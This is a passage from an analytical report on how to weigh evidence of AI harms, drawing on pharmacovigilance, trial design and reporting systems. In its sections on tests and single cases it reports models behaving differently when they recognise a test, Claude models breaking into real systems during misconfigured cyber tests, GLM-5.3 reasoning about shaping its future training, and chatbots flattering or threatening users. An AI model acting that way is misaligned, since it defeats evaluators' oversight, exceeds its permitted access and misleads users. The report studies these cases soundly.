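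This resembles medicine's ranking, except that the rubric counts "relevant case studies" as empirical evidence alongside controlled experiments. A documented failure can therefore outweigh a panel of experts, whereas reviewers using GRADE would nearly always rate a case report "very low". The rubric also depends on expert opinion, which it ranks lower, because experts would award the grades through surveys, workshops and audits. The rubric acknowledges that many of its criteria call for judgement.

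*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is closer to the medical model. It sets out 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system and compare their results with other people's. These trials measure "uplift", roughly how much the system improves what people can do, though organisations define the word differently, which the paper describes as a problem. Benchmarks cannot measure uplift because they test the AI system alone.

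Trials of AI have some problems that drug trials seldom have. People in the control group may secretly use a chatbot, or the company may update the model partway through. The paper also warns against relying on participants from rich, Western, educated populations, and treats a single trial as evidence only about the model, task and group of people it tested.

It sets a strict threshold for statistical significance in new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, researchers would then need about 107 people in each of two groups instead of about 63. To have the same chance of detecting that effect among disabled participants alone, they would have to recruit about 4,300 people if 5 per cent of volunteers were disabled.

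The stricter threshold is sensible for a company that wants to advertise how much its product helps workers. It suits a warning less well, because it makes a real danger easier to miss. For the worst dangers, researchers also cannot run a trial that counts real attacks, so they have to use practice tasks and argue about how well those predict what an attacker could do.

### When tests stop giving answers

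Capable models have made some tests much less useful. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on earlier trends and some information from Anthropic, as well as the test scores.

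Anthropic had similar trouble. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the results to be informative. Anthropic still rated the risk "low", though with less confidence. METR agreed that the risk was low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

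For its previous report, in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed its staff about how they used the model. Their testimony helped to support the company's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found the survey to be poor evidence because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR did not object to using testimony as such, and recommended a bigger and better survey.

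METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion anyway, partly because there were no public reports of the model automating research in any key field. Relying on the lack of reports is reasonable here, because scientists and journalists would probably have noticed such automation. The same inference would fail for the bookkeeper's hiring tool, because rejected applicants rarely know why they were rejected.

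Models can also recognise when researchers are testing them, and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, lists its findings on more than a dozen model releases in *Scheming research*. It declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, the model's output mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. OpenAI has found it difficult even to establish whether a model thinks it is in a test, because the model's reasoning on the subject can become so elaborate. The company published examples so that readers could judge for themselves.

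### Single cases that changed a judgement

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but the test had been misconfigured. Two weeks later the company raised its rating for the risk of misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to recent incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company had changed some of its security and training practices by the end of August. The company did both without waiting for an estimate of how often such incidents happen.

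Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests. Staff discovered this while collecting records for METR, and found a fourth break-in in those tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to read, which turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search with only a half chance of catching each incident would still find all four about one time in sixteen.

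Outside reviewers also reason from single cases. In March, METR (2026) noted a few minor instances of bad behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that there were others. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

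A missed case can be strong evidence about a monitoring system, but only if the case was picked at random. A system that catches 99 per cent of bad behaviour has a 1 per cent chance of missing a randomly picked case, while one that catches 70 per cent has a 30 per cent chance, so a miss is thirty times as likely with the weaker system. Among a million cases, however, even the better system would miss 10,000, so reviewers who see only the misses cannot tell the two systems apart. They need to know how many cases there were and how the examples were chosen, just as doctors needed to know how families had reached Wakefield's clinic.

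Højmark and Newman (2026) were reading transcripts of ordinary tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, when they noticed that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect its later training. They had not tried to provoke this, and the tests did not mention training. In the examples in their Apollo report, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. The worry is that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until its training was over.

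The discovery shows that the behaviour occurs and gives other researchers something to look for, but "occasionally" does not establish how often it happens. Højmark and Newman offer a best guess about the cause, discuss alternatives, and urge developers who see such reasoning during training to disclose it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a quantitative way to study why some traits become more common during training. Apollo thinks qualitative arguments currently dominate that debate.

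### Is there a double standard?

Four episodes in a laboratory's tests contributed to a formal review of its models and practices. A woman in Utah who thought ChatGPT was turning her son against his medication could not find a phone number for OpenAI. A single episode seems to count as evidence when a researcher finds it but not when a user reports it.

The frameworks select evidence more by the type of harm than by who reports it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered outsiders up to $25,000 for a technique that reliably defeats their biological safeguards, so a stranger's report can matter a great deal. But if a professor proved that a model rates disabled applicants too low, the finding would not cross a threshold in any of the three frameworks. The choice of harms still affects groups unequally, because discrimination by definition falls on marginalised groups more often than a pandemic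 does.

Users have also forced changes outside the frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more flattering. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the measured results, which looked good, over their judgement. It withdrew the update within days, after a public outcry in which users complained and posted examples. It later promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when it could not measure them precisely.

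One defense of the present practice is that researchers' episodes come with full logs. An evaluator may have the model's instructions, its actions and sometimes its written reasoning, whereas a complaint may contain only what somebody remembers. This justifies giving the researcher's episode more weight at first, but the complaint is still worth investigating, because chatbot users can often supply the conversation and the company may hold the rest of the record.

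Full logs do not always help the public either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Readers have to take the reviewers' word for what that evidence showed, so for them it is testimony. METR has earned some trust by explaining what it could and could not disclose, but trusting METR for that reason is still a judgement about a witness's credibility.

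Another advantage is that researchers can run the same test many times and change one detail, much as the bookkeeper's adviser could resubmit her answers in a faster voice. Companies could also test users' reports this way, if they repeat the test often enough. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, 100 repetitions have a less than 10 per cent chance of reproducing it, and about 3,000 have a 95 per cent chance. Running that many is easy for a company but hard for a complainant. Long conversations are more difficult to repeat, because the user's next message depends on what the chatbot has just written.

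The best reply is that companies cannot wait to learn how often a severe harm occurs, because the first clear case of a catastrophe might also be the last. They have to act on near misses and early signs. A one in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths amounts to ten expected deaths. This justifies a lower standard of proof for severe risks, but it does not justify ignoring smaller harms that have already happened. Companies can often measure how common those harms are, because they have the conversations.

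The two kinds of harm also differ in who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger. But an applicant who suspects a hiring tool has to show that it harmed her, and until she does, the employer can keep using it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes changing this by requiring a "Validity Case" for systems that make consequential claims about people. An institution would have to state exactly what it infers from a score, give its evidence, and say what it will do if the evidence fails.

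Mukundan and colleagues describe an employer that predicts how long applicants will stay in a job and treats a low prediction as a sign of laziness. Even a very accurate prediction would not support that conclusion, because people also leave jobs over bad conditions or for better offers. The applicant should be able to challenge the conclusion without having to prove that she works hard. In the bookkeeper's case, the developer would have to show that a low score means a worse answer rather than a slower one. If it could not, the employer might have to stop using the score in that way and reconsider the people it had rejected. Justifying the use of slow speech to reject applicants would take small developers time and money, but it would not require a 186-page risk report.

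## How reports can be weighed, and how much evidence is enough to act

Until a law makes developers justify their scores in this way, regulators will mostly have to start from complaints, and they need a way to decide which ones to investigate. Drug-safety agencies have worked on this problem for decades, using reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. Each report describes one person and may be mistaken, and the agency often doesn't know how many people took the drug. It therefore looks for a signal, which is a pattern in the reports strong enough to justify an investigation but not to prove that the drug caused the side effect.

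### Finding a signal

A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Among reports about one drug, a is the number that mention a certain side effect and b is the number that don't. For all other drugs, c and d are the same counts. If 12 of 200 reports about a sleeping pill mention fainting (6 per cent), and 100 of 10,000 reports about other drugs do (1 per cent), the PRR is 6.

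*A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a Japanese study of antibiotics, gives the usual screening thresholds. The PRR must be at least 2, the number of cases at least 3, and chi-squared, which measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance, at least 4. The sleeping pill easily meets these thresholds, with a chi-squared of about 45.

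A PRR of 6 does not mean that the pill makes fainting six times as likely, because the ratio would be the same whether the 200 reports came from 5,000 patients or five million. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that such measures can only suggest hypotheses and cannot estimate risks.

The ratio also depends on what else people report. If a newspaper story prompts 1,000 people to report that the pill gives them nightmares, 12 of the pill's 1,200 reports mention fainting and the PRR falls to 1. The signal disappears, although just as many people are fainting. Publicity can also create a signal. After the press coverage of the MMR vaccine, parents' reports might well have produced a high ratio for autism. That would have been a good reason to run the studies that found no link, but not to withdraw the vaccine.

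According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), low thresholds produce more false signals than reviewers can handle, which leaves less time for the real ones, while high thresholds delay or prevent the discovery of a side effect. The agency also reports that analysing age groups and regions separately works better than analysing them together in large international databases, but may not in small ones, where a group may have too few reports.

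A regulator could apply the same arithmetic to complaints about hiring tools. If 12 of 200 complaints about one tool mentioned slow speech, against 100 of 10,000 complaints about others, the regulator would have a reason to ask for the tool's scores. But staff would have to record slow speech as a category. If they filed those 12 complaints under "technical fault", the count *a* would be zero.

### Which groups report more than expected

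Drug agencies usually start with a drug and a side effect. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, start with the people who report, and test whether some group appears more often than its size would predict. If 10 per cent of applicants are disabled but 20 per cent of complaints come from disabled applicants, the group is overrepresented by a factor of 2. That factor combines two things:

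overrepresentation = relative risk of harm × relative reports per harm

Both terms on the right compare the group with the average for everyone. If a group is overrepresented by a factor of 1.75, and the researchers can safely assume that it files no more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm, its risk must be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

Dai and her colleagues tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and looked for any that was overrepresented at least twofold. Three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29, after 34, 61 and 69 reports. The authorities had received the reports each version needed by dates between 22 February and 28 March 2021. The first published analysis of such reports did not separate them by age and sex,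 and later studies confirmed that young men were most affected. But the researchers ran the test in hindsight and knew which condition to examine. At the time, doctors' case reports had raised the suspicion about myocarditis.

The test can also fail. If disabled applicants suffer three times the average harm but file a third as many reports per harm, the factor is 1 and the test doesn't flag them. When two groups suffer equally, the test tends to flag the larger one first. It also requires the group's share of all applicants, which an employer can't calculate if many people don't disclose a disability.

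### Did the system cause this harm?

A signal concerns many reports together. To judge a single case, doctors often use a checklist that Claudio Naranjo and his colleagues in Toronto published in 1981. It has ten questions about a suspected drug reaction, and an unknown answer scores zero. A total of 9 or more rates the drug as a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 as "probable", 1 to 4 as "possible", and anything lower as "doubtful". Most of the questions have some equivalent in the case of the bookkeeper and the screening tool.

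| Question about the drug | Yes | No | Equivalent for the screening tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have earlier reports established this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Published findings that such tools mark down slow speech |
| Did the reaction follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | The rejection followed the tool's score |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped? | +1 | 0 | A recruiter who judges her answers without the tool passes her |
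| Did it return when the patient restarted? | +2 | −1 | The tool scores the same recording low again |
| Could something else alone have caused it? | −1 | +2 | Weak answers, or a job already filled |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | No good equivalent |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | No good equivalent |
| Was it worse at a higher dose? | +1 | 0 | Slower readings of the same words score lower |
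| Had the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | Another tool built on the same model had rejected her |
| Did objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 | The rejection email |

With only her complaint and the email as evidence, the bookkeeper's case scores 3, which makes the tool a "possible" cause. If the developer lets an investigator run the tool and a recruiter judges her answers, the third, fourth, fifth and eighth questions could add six points, which would make the tool a "definite" cause. The strength of her case therefore depends largely on whether the developer cooperates.

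The question about other causes can change the score by three points, since the answer either adds two or subtracts one. This is reasonable, because other explanations make the suspected one less certain. But people who are poor, ill or grieving nearly always have another possible cause. The British man whose delusions ChatGPT affirmed had taken drugs, owed money and lost someone close to him, so his case would lose a point on this question however bad the chatbot's responses had been.

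The stop-and-restart test is harder to apply in some AI cases. A doctor should not give a recovering patient his chatbot back to see whether the delusions return, but a researcher can enter his saved messages into the same model and examine the replies. The developer may have changed the model since the patient used it, so investigators need to know which version he used. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a draft incident form for recording the version and whether the system was the main cause or one of several contributors.

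The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden have a simpler scale, which runs from "certain" to "unlikely" and doesn't use a point score. It has separate categories for reports that need more data and for those that nobody can assess. An AI regulator would need such categories too, so that a complaint doesn't look weak merely because the company holds the logs needed to assess it.

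### Weighing interviews

Neither method suits the interviews with thirty disabled job-seekers. Reviewers can rate findings from such research with GRADE-CERQual, a relative of GRADE published in 2015. They take a finding that several studies support, start at "high" confidence, and lower the rating if they have serious concerns about any of four things:

- methodological limitations, such as interviewers who chose participants badly or asked leading questions
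- coherence, or how well the finding fits everything the participants said, including accounts that contradict it
- adequacy, meaning whether there are enough data and whether they are detailed enough
- relevance, or how closely the people and places studied match those in question.

Suppose five careful studies find that some disabled people abandon applications that require a recording, but every participant came through a charity in a large British city. A reviewer advising the EU might lower the finding's CERQual rating to "moderate" because the studies' setting is only partly relevant to the EU. The same studies would rate poorly under GRADE because they have no comparison group. CERQual does not require one, because it rates how well a finding represents people's experience, not the size of an effect. A moderate rating could support a rule that employers must offer a written alternative,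 but employers could not use it to estimate how many applicants will ask for one.

CERQual is demanding enough to expose weak community research. For *Queering the Audits* (2026), 16 people at a single conference examined four invented AI systems for harms to queer people. Most participants were professionals in related fields, and the organisers did not record demographics. They had no conventional audit of the same systems for comparison. The paper acknowledges these limits and calls itself a proof of concept. A reviewer would probably lower the rating for adequacy and relevance, though a harm the participants described might still be worth testing for. CERQual can't help where nobody has done the interviews.

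### Asking users

Some projects collect reports directly from the people who use a system or are subjected to it. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a large American hospital system where doctors could comment on AI-written notes inside the app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used one AI scribe in 50,123 appointments. They left 467 written comments, fewer than one per hundred appointments. The researchers kept the 390 comments that related to safety, and 72 of these concerned medication, including wrong doses and misspelt drug names.

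Only 55 of the doctors commented, and one of them wrote 151 of the comments. Another 67 comments formed a cluster about sleep medicine and seem to come from a single specialist. A proportional reporting ratio (PRR) calculated from these comments might make the scribe look especially bad at sleep medicine, when doctors in other fields may have corrected its mistakes without commenting.

Checking notes directly gives some idea of how many failures can go unreported. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes from three AI scribes and verified at least one failure in 177 of them, or 31.3 per cent. At that rate, the hospital system would have had about 15,700 faulty notes. This is only a rough comparison, because the products and setting were different and many of the failures may have been too minor for a doctor to mention. Patients could not comment in the hospital's app, so a false entry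 about drug use, like the one in Rebecca Green's notes, would have been reported there only if the doctor noticed it.

*Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025), a report on face scans at American airport security, is based on travellers' own accounts. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, collected 420 questionnaires about trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. The scans are officially voluntary, but 233 travellers had seen no sign about their right to refuse, and only four reported that an officer had asked for their consent. Of the 237 who asked to opt out, 195 succeeded.

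The league found its respondents through its website, newsletters and social media, where it was also telling people that they could refuse a face scan. More than half of the respondents tried to refuse, which is probably far above the share among all travellers. The percentages therefore describe people the campaign reached. Some findings don't depend on percentages, however. Twenty-three travellers reported that officers had given them false information, for instance that the scan was compulsory. Even a few such reports are a good reason to check how the agency trains its officers. The agency's complaint system had no category for face scans, but a federal oversight board found 97 complaints that mentioned them.

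Researchers can also use what people post without being asked. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy or feeling attached to it began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. A monitoring method that used only the posts available at the time could have detected the rise by October 2024, six months before OpenAI released the flattering update that it had to withdraw. People post what they find new or upsetting, so the trend doesn't measure how common such use was or how often it did harm. Reddit's users also don't represent ChatGPT's users well.

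Somebody still has to combine the reports and act on them. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, contrast two American systems. The vaccine database is meant for finding unusual numbers of reports, whereas the consumer finance bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must answer it. A customer may get a refund without anyone noticing that the bank has treated thousands of others the same way. The paper also describes FairFare, which pools pay data from ride-hailing drivers and has helped them organise and win legislation. The couriers who each lose two pounds a week could use something similar. But such projects often depend on grants, people can flood them with false reports, and companies may be free to ignore the results.

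### People who never report

Epidemiologists sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two lists. If a regulator has 60 complaints about a hiring tool, a disability charity knows of 40 cases, and eight people are on both lists, then the regulator has found eight of the charity's 40, or a fifth. If the regulator's 60 complaints are also a fifth of all cases, there are 300 cases in total.

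This estimate works only if appearing on one list does not make a person more likely to appear on the other. In practice, the same confident people may complain to both. If 20 people were on both lists, the estimate would fall to 120, even if the true number were still 300. The estimate also leaves out anyone who had no chance of getting onto either list.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some reporting systems accept anonymous or confidential reports to encourage people to come forward. This can help people who keep quiet out of fear, such as some migrants, but it doesn't help a job-seeker who thinks she failed because she interviewed badly. To reach her, researchers would have to contact a random sample of everyone who opened the application page and ask what happened, without asking whether AI had harmed them. Employers would have to supply the contact details,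 and the sample would still miss people who gave up before entering any.

### How likely does a harm have to be?

Even with good methods, officials will often have to decide before they are sure. Suppose that acting costs C whether or not the harm is real, and averts a loss of L if it is. If the probability that the harm is real is p, acting averts a loss of p × L on average, so it is worthwhile when

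p > C / L

If the cost of acting (C) is 1 and the victims' loss without action (L) is 20, officials should act when the probability of harm exceeds 5 per cent. If they count the victims' losses at half their true value, L falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 10 per cent. They might do this unintentionally, for example by measuring harm in lost wages when most victims are badly paid or out of work.

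Weak evidence can meet the lower threshold for action but not the higher one. For example, officials might first give a suspected harm a 2 per cent chance of being real, then receive a cluster of complaints that is four times as likely if the harm is real as if it is not. The probability rises to about 7.5 per cent. They should act if they count the losses in full, but not if they count only half of them.

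The probability needed to act also depends on what officials propose to do. Asking the developer for its scores might cost 0.1 and be worthwhile at a probability of 0.5 per cent. Taking the tool off the market might cost 10 and require a probability of 50 per cent. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests a similar escalation, in which each type of incident moves through phases and regulators demand more reporting and oversight as it crosses set thresholds.

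Nobody knows p or L precisely, and a company and its critics will choose different values. Adding up losses can also be unfair, since a small saving for each of a million customers could outweigh the ruin of one family. But officials who use the formula at least have to state whose losses they have counted.

### Do scientists have to make these judgements?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make such judgements too. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

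Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let someone else decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this objection and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 7 per cent has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 7 per cent.

Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's case in 2000 by looking at decisions scientists make before they reach any final probability. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver in different years disagreed about which showed cancer. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous risks needless regulation, while calling it harmless risks leaving people unprotected. Douglas thinks values can help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but values are not evidence themselves, so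 scientists may not believe whatever suits their values.

Labellers face the same choice when they decide whether a chatbot's reply encourages self-harm. If 40 of 1,000 replies clearly do and 60 are doubtful, the result could be anywhere from 4 to 10 per cent. Gregor Betz, a more recent defender of Jeffrey's side, would have researchers publish that range and explain what it depends on. This is good advice because it lets the public dispute the choice. It is less useful to an auditor who must pass or fail the chatbot, or to someone writing labelling instructions that will settle thousands of doubtful cases before anybody sees a result. It would be better for a regulator to set the standard for such decisions openly than for each labeller to apply a private one.

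### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Politicians and companies often oppose AI laws by arguing that nobody has yet shown enough harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote one example in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, from Jacob Helberg, an American policy adviser, who called action against AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem that really doesn't exist". They reply that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that waits for evidence before acting will systematically neglect certain harms.

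Companies choose what to disclose, which biases the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on its causes. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, such as openly hostile statements about a group, more than the subtler associations that remain after developers train a model not to make such statements. Most of the researchers come from a few countries, and in their work on fairness they study race and gender more than caste, which matters a great deal in India. Many also work for AI companies or have taken money from them.

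Casper and colleagues compare recent statements about AI with earlier ones from the tobacco and fossil-fuel disputes. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that weak evidence is enough. The evidence on smoking was already strong in 1965. The US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Evidence for some feared AI harms is much thinner, and a company's self-interest doesn't make it stronger.

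Their best argument separates substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to assess risks, keep records and report incidents. Process rules produce evidence, so a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt them, even where it can be a reason to postpone substantive rules. This fits the formula, because a process rule usually has a low C. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, and found in February 2025 that the EU had adopted most of them at least partly, while Britain and the United States had adopted very few.

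One of Casper and colleagues' main targets is a group of 17 researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who argued in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues found the group's proposals vague and complained that five of its members had not listed their ties to AI businesses. An expanded group published a more detailed version in 2025, this time listing competing interests. The group acknowledges that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used uncertainty to prevent action, and it wants policy to speed up the production of evidence. It recommends testing models before release, making companies disclose more, monitoring harms after release, and protecting outside researchers from legal threats.

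By 2025, the two sides agreed on most of what governments should do first. They still differ on how much evidence should come before a costly restriction. Bommasani's group also puts more weight on marginal risk, the harm that AI adds to what would happen without it. For the bookkeeper, this means asking whether human recruiters would have treated her any better. That question is fair if the alternative to the tool is a recruiter who also marks down slow speech. But similar treatment by recruiters would be a poor reason to leave the tool unregulated, since both employers and developers can be required to treat her fairly.

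Neither programme is designed mainly for her. Many of the 15 measures apply to "frontier" systems, and Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on cost or computing power as a practical way to decide which developers to cover. A small company's hiring tool could fall below any such threshold and still reject thousands of disabled people.

### When acting too soon hurts the same people

False or exaggerated alarms can also harm people. In October 1995 British officials warned that certain contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk had risen from about one woman in 7,000 to two in 7,000, which is still lower than the risk during pregnancy. Many women stopped taking the pill, pregnancies rose, especially among teenagers, and researchers estimated that about 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales. The warning was right that the risk had doubled, but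 women needed the absolute risk to judge it.

Warnings about AI could do similar damage. If a chatbot company sent the police to every user its software flagged as psychotic, and only one in eight of them was ill, most visits would be to people who were well. A police visit can be dangerous, particularly for Black people and for people with a mental illness. Withdrawing a speech tool because it makes errors with some accents might leave a deaf person without captions. C should include such harms, and the people who would suffer them should help estimate them.

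The Dutch tax office shows the danger of counting only some of the costs. It acted on weak evidence, and parents suffered for its mistakes. Suppose that investigating a family costs the office 500 euros, and that stopping the family's benefit saves 10,000 if the parents are cheating. If the office counts only its own costs, it should act once the probability of cheating exceeds 5 per cent. If stopping the benefit also costs an honest family 40,000 euros in debts and lost work, the probability has to exceed 81 per cent, which is far higher than a missing receipt could justify.
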